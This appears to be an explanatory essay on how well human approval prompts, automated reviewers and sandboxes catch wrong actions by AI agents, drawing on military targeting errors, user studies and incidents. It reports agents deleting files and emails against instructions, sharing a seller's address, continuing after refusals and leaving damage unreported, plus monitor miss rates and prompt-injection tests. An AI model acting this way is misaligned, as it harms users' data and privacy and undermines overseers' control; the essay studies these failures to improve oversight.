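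Legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey think it's a mistake to focus on whether an AI system misidentified the school. In their view, AI turned bad data into decisions so quickly that it removed the delays in which people verify and doubt. The reporting offers some support for this. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalizing those targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that this work had to be done within days after negotiations with Iran collapsed.

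A wrong target can pass through human review even when no modern AI is involved. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research that attributed half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Crootof blames the Pentagon's target-selection process and its decision to scrap its program for reducing civilian harm, whether or not AI was involved.

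The Minab entry was also wrong for around a decade, and for most of that time there was no hurry. Speed could explain why nobody caught the error in the final days, and why so many old entries became live targets at once, but not why nobody corrected it in 2020 or 2023. The hurry was also partly a choice. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, pointed out that the US had launched the operation by choice and planned these targets in advance.

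All these accounts include the stale record, and none claims that Maven created the military label. They differ on what stopped people from noticing that the record was out of date. Bloomberg's account is the most recent and has the most sources, so it probably deserves more weight than the early denials that technology played a part. But it is a second-hand description of an unpublished document, and it doesn't establish whether the same staff would have checked the school without Maven.

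### A shorter review in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that they often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

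The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, spending more time on the same check would have achieved little. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that the system has picked a woman by mistake, but it can't distinguish a male civilian from a male fighter. In Minab, by contrast, people had made the original classification, and the target apparently went through several stages of review. No published account gives the time anyone spent on the school.

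### Why several reviews can amount to one

An extra reviewer might catch a wrong target that the others miss, but only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer misses a wrong target with probability *m*, and their misses are independent, then *n* reviewers all miss it with probability *m*ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. If they all miss it for the same reason, the probability stays at *m* however many reviewers there are.

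Suppose 20 out of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian buildings. Three reviewers check each target, each gathering fresh evidence and missing one error in five. On average, 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16 errors get past all three, so most likely none do. Now suppose all three reviewers look up the building's classification in the same database, which wrongly lists all 20 as military. All 20 get through, and a fourth reviewer who uses the database won't stop any of them. A single reviewer with a current satellite image, who still misses one error in five, would cut the expected number to four.

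The reviewers in the Minab case had different jobs, but the later stages took the target's classification as given. Involving an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander can make a process look more independent than it is. A lawyer asked whether the US may attack an enemy naval facility will correctly answer yes. Someone estimating civilian deaths will arrive at a low number if the file describes the building as an unoccupied military site. Just Security argues that the legal review could not have exposed the error if it relied on the DIA's label.

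Repeated approval can also make people more confident without adding evidence. Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the site's classification stayed high as it moved through the stages. A commander who learns that analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers have all cleared a target will naturally feel surer of it, even if they all relied on one entry from years ago. Each reviewer also has less reason to check if the others seem to have done so already, as happened with the planners in the Belgrade case.

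A wrong target can pass review even when independent evidence contradicts it. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane and killed 290 people. According to Crootof, the ship's combat system had labeled the plane with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew trusted the icon despite hard data that contradicted it. In Minab, the analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 had looked at the site and recorded them correctly, but the observation had no way of reaching the people who approved the strike. A useful check needs a source outside the record, and any disagreement between that source and the record has to put the target on hold until someone resolves it.

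Such a check can be simple. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Looking up 1,000 locations by hand on maps and the web, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for ten analysts. Public sources can be wrong, and an enemy could plant a fake school on a map, so a match should prompt someone to get a new picture of the building rather than automatically remove the target from the list. Palantir's new function may help in the same way if it searches outside the target database, but it will repeat the reviewers' mistake if it only rereads the entry they have already seen.

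## How often do people catch a wrong action at the approval prompt?

The reviewers in the Minab case could consult imagery, databases and lawyers. A person answering an agent's approval prompt usually has only a line or two of text and a few seconds, and nobody else looks at the request. In one experiment from August 2026, people under those conditions stopped about 14% of wrong actions. In another from the same month, they stopped 40% to 60%, depending on how the system asked them.

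### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The lower figure comes from a test Anthropic ran before auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, became the default setting. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. At one point in each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

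The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). With so many participants, the margin of error on the testers' rate is only about two percentage points.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
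|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the software, they would have stopped 943, a catch rate of 89.6%. The rate was 89.0% for the software alone and 13.6% for the tester alone.

The testers added less protection than their overall catch rate of 13.6% would suggest. At that rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the software missed, but they caught only 6. The commands that got past the software were apparently harder for people to catch too, perhaps because they looked less alarming.

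The 89.6% figure doesn't predict how well a person and the software would work together in a real product. The testers had to answer every prompt. Someone who saw only the few requests the software was unsure about might read them more carefully.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the natural explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue can't account for most of the misses, and shorter sessions alone wouldn't prevent them.

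There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure holds generally. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in a product announcement that defended the new default. The announcement doesn't include the list of commands or the number of harmless ones that the testers and auto mode blocked. The second omission matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who notices a destructive command in a throwaway environment might reasonably approve it anyway, and the vendor recorded only whether people approved, not whether they noticed. People protecting their own files would probably block more. But the test commands were plainly dangerous, so they were easier to catch than a wrong target. The request to delete orders-old would have stood out less, since the administrator had just asked for a deletion.

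Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate, unless the owner of a live system knows things about it that the testers and the software don't. The study didn't examine that possibility.

### Yan's simulated day

Ting Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, looked at everyday errands and had no funding from an AI company. The final sample was 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which covered morning email and calendar tasks, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening.

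The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain language and showed the amount, recipient or data involved. The assistant was simulated, so no participant risked real money or data.

Yan compared three designs:

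- **Approval of every action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automated review.** A model had examined the actions in advance. It let 8 run and sent 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreach actions.
- **User-written rules.** Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

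| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the gap with approval of every action remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some participants in the rules group joined later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the original participants, who were randomly assigned. Participants allowed nearly all required actions in every design, so the people who blocked more overreach weren't simply refusing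 everything.

The rules performed badly mainly because people used them to postpone the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions the group faced triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so users had personally approved 90% of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

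People with rules allowed 67% of the overreach actions that reached them as prompts, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. The comparison is uneven, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see those prompts. But the rules group had a higher approval rate for each of the seven actions. It's less clear why. Having written a rule may have made people feel that the system was already protecting them. This can't be confirmed from Yan's data, though participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those whose design blocked the least.

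Approving an action nobody requested also isn't always a mistake. When participants had to approve every action, 30 out of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it. Excluding the call from the count raises the share of overreach that this group blocked from about 60% to about 68%. Some participants who bought the $12 travel insurance presumably wanted it.

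Comparing people's approvals with their earlier answers gives better evidence of error. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. In the rules group, people who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the matching overreach action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, but it's hard to believe that all of them did.

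### Why did people do so much better in one study?

Anthropic found that software did far better than people, but Yan's participants did best when they approved every action themselves. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's auto mode blocked commands itself, while Yan's model could only pass a request to the participant, who then decided.

Yan's model flagged all seven overreach actions, and people then approved 46% of them. The 59.6% and 53.9% figures therefore both come from people answering the same seven prompts, and Yan reports no test of the difference between them. If the model had blocked every action it sent for approval, no overreach would have happened, but the user would also have lost three required actions, including the ride to the airport.

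In this comparison, people in the automated group didn't refuse more overreach, even though software filtered out the routine requests. They saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8. This is only weak evidence about filtering. Even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so filtering could still help in a long working day.

That leaves the gap between 14% and 60% for people answering prompts on their own.

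Session length might explain a few points of the gap, but something else has to explain the rest. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared. Even early in their sessions, though, Anthropic's testers blocked only 17% of the dangerous prompts.

Wording probably matters more. Yan's participants read sentences like "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" and had to open a separate box to see the technical name of the tool. Coding agents usually show a command instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt contained a small script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. A short command can be just as hard to judge.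 The line "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

The participants also had different tasks. Yan's had only to make decisions as the assistant acted, and were told to do this as if they were supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers were in a coding study, so each prompt interrupted other work. As professionals, they presumably understood commands better than Yan's participants would have, but they may also have had far more practice at clicking past dialog boxes.

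The errors also differed in kind and frequency. Almost two in five actions in Yan's study were overreach, so a participant who had just stopped the assistant from reading her bank transactions had reason to expect more overreach. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, in some cases after dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary use. Yan's questions were also ones people could answer without looking anything up, such as whether they wanted a lounge pass.

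Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. But Yan's conditions were about as favorable as an approval prompt is likely to get, with clear wording, a short session and participants who had been told to supervise. Participants still let through about two in five unrequested actions.

### What happens at work

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company thinks this suggests that many people approve reflexively, and notes that users reject plans far more often than single actions. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%.

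A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of how often people catch wrong actions, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. Suppose a developer answers 1,000 prompts and two of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. A developer who catches dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers has about a 75% chance of approving both. That developer might also reject 30 harmless requests because they were unnecessary or badly timed, and so have a lower approval rate than the perfect reviewer. Only a test that plants known errors can measure how many of them people catch.

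Many developers have also stopped seeing the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, so users in those sessions have no prompt at which to catch a wrong action.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. This agrees with the experiment, but it's weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the data came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use it for training and analysis.

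Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their file access. Most came from the issue trackers of software projects. In 158 cases, someone had suffered confirmed harm. The rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

Failures of user review contributed to the problems described in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. A few reports fall into both groups. These counts can't be used to calculate how often people catch wrong actions, because the successes are mostly missing. A developer who refuses a bad command has little reason to write about it online.

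The reports show what a reviewer would have had to notice. In 76 reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50, it understood the task but went too far. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code.

Another agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde (~). The command line reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead. The agent had chosen the right file and the command contained the right name, so a reviewer could have caught the error only by remembering how the command line treats a tilde.

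Users also could not rely on the agent to tell them afterwards. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where the report recorded its reaction. Some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover it.

### How developers decide

Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle approval requests. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything.

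These are self-reports, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Anthropic's testers were different people in a different setting, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% for plainly dangerous commands would be surprising if nearly half of all developers read every request carefully.

For errors in an agent's targets and assumptions, the shortcuts people described are more worrying than the skimming. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Two thirds said they are less willing to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. These habits are sensible and should catch a good deal of overreach.

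A wrong target such as orders-old gets past most of them because the person expects the request and it fits the task. Looking harder at a deletion doesn't help if the prompt contains no sign of the error. In a similar case, one interviewee using Codex or another such tool approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did something else.

In the survey, 82.2% of practitioners also said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That is reasonable if the environment is isolated. But in the Claude incidents, the staff and the models both wrongly believed it was, and a reviewer who shared that belief would have had one more reason to approve the action.

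Even after a correct refusal, the agent may act on the same mistaken assumption in a way that doesn't require a prompt. The interviewee who approved the unexpected action also described refusing several requests while debugging with Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. An agent's makers often intend it to try another approach after a refusal, but blocking one command doesn't necessarily correct the assumption that produced it.

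### One permission for every buyer

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including a used keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he gave the agent his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages so that it could reply without a new prompt each time.

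Muse accepted an offer, sent the buyer the address and arranged a visit for that evening without Robb's knowledge. Robb was out when the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer sent several messages and at 9:27 received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38, upset, and gave Robb a bad rating.

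Robb told the Associated Press he had thought Muse would check with him before it accepted an offer or shared his address (*He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He later learned that his standing permission covered a reply template that contained the address. A Meta executive said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

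Meta and Robb can both be right, because the software had permission to send the messages but Robb hadn't meant to authorize a stranger's visit. He had made one decision about a category, "Marketplace messages", before any buyer, price or time existed, and he had no later prompt at which to object. Most of Yan's participants instead kept the decision for later and then approved too much.

The reply "Yep I'm here!" was a different sort of error. Muse had assumed, without checking, that Robb, the seller, was at home. Robb might have caught the error if he had been asked to approve each message, because he knew where he was. Muse later suggested changing the automatic replies so that they wouldn't say he was home unless that had been confirmed.

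Telling Muse to stop sharing the address may not have been enough. According to a column in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, which draws on The Guardian's reporting, Robb told Muse not to give out his address again and then asked some friends to test it, and Muse gave the address to five more people. The account is second-hand, and the test was informal.

### False assumptions remain untested

None of these experiments directly tests whether people detect a false background assumption, where a request looks right but is wrong because of a fact outside the prompt, such as the refund program's daily use of orders-old. In Anthropic's study, the danger was visible in the command. In Yan's, participants could recognize overreach by comparing the description with the task.

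The existing results allow only a rough guess at how often people would catch a false assumption. Most of Anthropic's testers either didn't read the dangerous command or didn't act on what they read, and someone who approves without reading will miss a false assumption too. A careful reader would also have to suspect a problem and look something up. The catch rate in similar conditions is therefore probably below 13.6%. But the testers were in an unfamiliar environment, and the rate could be much higher for an administrator who knows her own systems well enough to recognize orders-old immediately.

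A suitable experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Participants would work on systems they had used for some time, and a few of the agent's requests would describe the action accurately but depend on a false assumption, such as that a backup exists. Participants could discover the error by checking elsewhere, which would take perhaps a minute. The researchers would need to record both whether participants checked and how they answered, to distinguish those who never checked from those who checked but misread the evidence.

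## Can software do the checking instead?

Software can replace the person at the approval prompt in two ways. An automated reviewer can judge each proposed action, or a technical limit can make some actions impossible whatever the agent believes, such as a list of allowed network addresses or a credential that works for a single task. In the shop, a reviewer might block the deletion of orders-old because the administrator never named that database. A credential that works only on trial-2 would make the same deletion fail even without a reviewer.

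### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

In current versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions start in auto mode unless someone has changed the setting, according to Anthropic's documentation. Each action the agent proposes can go through up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules come first. If a user or company has written a rule that forbids an action or always requires a prompt, Anthropic applies it before the reviewer gets involved. Actions that only read or search files go ahead.
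2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because version control, which records earlier versions of the code, normally lets the user inspect them later.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking.
4. If the first pass flags the action, a second pass looks at the same information and reasons through it before deciding.

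The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's exact commands, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that it definitely owned a target. It removed the results because an attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. In Anthropic's tests, adding both back made the reviewer worse at catching overreach.

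More than twenty default rules describe what the reviewer should block. They cover irreversible destruction, sending internal data outside, weakening security, using credentials the agent happened to find, and changing shared resources the agent didn't create. The reviewer should judge a command by what it does rather than how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to consider the script's contents. It should also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

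A clear request from the user can make many risky actions acceptable. The exceptions are what Anthropic calls "hard denies", such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer still has to recognize the action to block it, and in an earlier test with 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, it missed 5.7%.

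After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user, who approves actions manually. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends instead.

Returning control to the user helps only if the user then decides well. The user faces the same kind of prompt at which Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. A user who knows that the software has just blocked three actions should be more careful than those testers, but participants in Yan's experiment still approved nearly half of the overreach that a model had flagged for them.

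### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the full system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases of overreach, and the system missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The first pass alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second pass avoids most of those unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through.

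In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

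Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic says the improvement came mainly from giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. That is encouraging for errors about targets, since a reviewer can't be expected to infer a fact it lacks.

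The comparison of flagged sessions also favors auto mode, with serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The grading model scored the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, each from 0 to 10. Manual sessions did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomized, and developers working on live systems may prefer to approve actions by hand. The rates also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, 10 of them harmful. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto sessions in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be about 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic didn't publish the totals. Nothing suggests that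 flagging explains the whole gap, but the percentages alone can't rule it out.

The grading could also favor auto mode. When the reviewer misses a harmful action, it is often because it overestimated what the user had agreed to. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will count those actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. People would have to regrade a sample to find out. Assigning users to a mode at random would deal with the other problems, though some users would presumably switch back.

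### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has a similar reviewer that covers fewer actions. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated area that restricts which files it can change and which network addresses it can reach. By default it has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A second Codex agent judges only the agent's requests to do something outside the sandbox.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone.

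| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions reviewed** | Most commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or that otherwise need approval |
| **Agent's visible messages** | Removed | Included |
| **Results from tools** | Removed | Relevant ones included |
| **When it stops** | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
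| **Overreach missed** | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The two companies used different cases, so the last row doesn't show that Codex has the better reviewer. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. That is a good measure of how rarely it blocks requests users would allow, but a poor measure of accuracy, because users who approve requests without reading them will have approved some bad ones.

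Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test both products against instructions hidden in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gap comes from the underlying models. Auto-review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by more than two thirds. Around the time Anthropic published these results, OpenAI released a new version, which could perform differently.

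OpenAI doesn't claim that Auto-review guarantees security. Trębacz and colleagues write that it could be misled in tests, and that an agent may do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry goes through the reviewer again and may still fail, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

### Which false beliefs can a reviewer catch?

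Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The reviewer could detect the mismatch by comparing only the role and the request.

In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The destination revealed the problem. In the third, a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Anthropic doesn't explain whether Claude mistook these jobs for its own. A command on that scale looks dangerous either way, but the same mistake about one colleague's job would have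 been much harder to spot.

Anthropic picked these successes for an announcement, so they can't show how often auto mode works. In all three cases, the reviewer could find the problem by comparing the action with the request or with a general rule, without having to discover any new fact about the world.

The deletion of orders-old would probably fail such a review, because the administrator never named it and deletion is irreversible. But the reviewer would not have the information that the refund program uses orders-old. It would also block the deletion of trial-2, the right database, for the same reason. The reviewer turns the agent's guess into a question for the administrator, who still has to know the answer. If she had looked at the list herself and typed "delete orders-old" by mistake, her explicit request would count in favor of the deletion.

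The assumption about the backup is even harder to check, because it doesn't appear in any command. Codex's reviewer receives tool results, so it might detect that the agent never checked the backup. It can also look things up without changing anything, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

A reviewer may also rely on the same wrong information as the agent. Suppose the shop once owned a server that now belongs to a supplier, but the server is still on the shop's list of trusted machines. The agent uses that list to decide that it may wipe the server, and the reviewer uses it to decide that the wipe is internal housekeeping. Their agreement doesn't confirm who owns the server, because both relied on the same list, just as the officers in the Minab case relied on one database entry.

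Anthropic ran auto mode's reviewer over the transcripts of the break-ins by Claude models. The reviewer would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks this was because that model's run looked so much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions not to block. The reviewer apparently treated the targets as part of the exercise, as the model had.

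The rule about returning control might still have helped. If the blocks were spread evenly, a 7% rate would produce the twentieth block after roughly 285 actions, and this run lasted more than 1,200. Somebody would then have had to look at the run, but they might have done so too late, and they might also have believed that the network was sealed.

Removing the agent's reasoning protects the reviewer from one source of false beliefs. Talk of a simulation, for example, misled Anthropic's offline monitor about Mythos 5. That monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because the model eventually wrote that it had caused harm. A monitor that depends on such admissions won't help much when the agent is unaware of its mistake.

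The better remedy is to give the reviewer evidence from the system itself. Auto mode now does this in a few places. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it gives the reviewer the project's current status, which shows what would be lost. Before the agent sends code somewhere, it tells the reviewer whether the destination is public or private. The shop could similarly supply a list of the programs that had read each database in the past week. Someone has to anticipate each such fact and arrange for the reviewer to receive it, which is probably why the examples so far concern common operations in software development.

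### An instruction is not a limit

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost control of her inbox even though she had given her agent the right instruction. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces her account. The agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages without showing her a plan. She told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to end the processes.

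The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called the move to her real inbox a "rookie mistake". That inbox was large enough to fill the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. The software then compressed the earlier material, a step called compaction, and Yue said her instruction got lost in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that an instruction given in the chat is always at risk of this because it shares the context window with the emails.

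When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is poor evidence against her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction and the agent could have taken it from there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the agent as having ignored her rule, which would be a different fault.

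The agent wrote the rule into a memory file that survives compaction. This should help if the instruction had dropped out of the context, but it won't help if the agent has the instruction and doesn't follow it. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse. In 38 of them the agent ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the context.

A technical limit would have worked in either case. Yue could have given the agent a login that let it read and label messages but not delete or move them. Even if the agent had then forgotten everything she said, it would have produced only a list of suggestions. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw also has a built-in response to the plain message "stop". She had phrased her orders differently, so the agent apparently treated them as more conversation.

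### What technical limits leave open

OpenAI (2026) describes how it restricts Codex within the company. The agent can reach approved websites but not blocked ones, and it needs approval to reach any unfamiliar site. Administrators set requirements that individual users cannot override. Codex also logs the user's requests, approval decisions and blocked connections, so that the security team can reconstruct what the user wanted as well as what the agent did.

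Such limits depend on the beliefs of whoever set them rather than the agent's, so an untested limit is another background assumption. The clearest example is the Claude incidents, in which two companies relied on a network being sealed when it wasn't.

Limits also protect only what lies outside them. In 42% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues examined for the extent of the damage, the harm reached beyond the agent's project. In the rest, a sandbox around the project would not have protected the damaged files. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project either, on the grounds that version control keeps a record of them. It usually does, but some of the permanent losses in the reports were of work that the user had not yet saved to version control.

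Tight limits also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found sandboxes that stopped agents from building or testing software. Users then faced repeated requests to run commands without the sandbox, and some turned it off.

Their alternative is to make changes provisional. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, puts an agent's changes in a holding area and leaves the original files as they were until the user accepts the result. They tried it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and needed less input from the user.

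When an agent has the wrong target, delaying permanent deletion has a great advantage over both reviewers and sandboxes, because nobody has to know beforehand which belief is false. If the shop's system disabled orders-old for a week before deleting it, the refund program would fail within minutes and somebody would find out why. The delay can't recover information that has already been sent outside the organization, such as in an email.

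### What the companies changed after the 2026 incidents

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and changed the conditions for resuming them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices it now asks of every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Anthropic follows these practices too.

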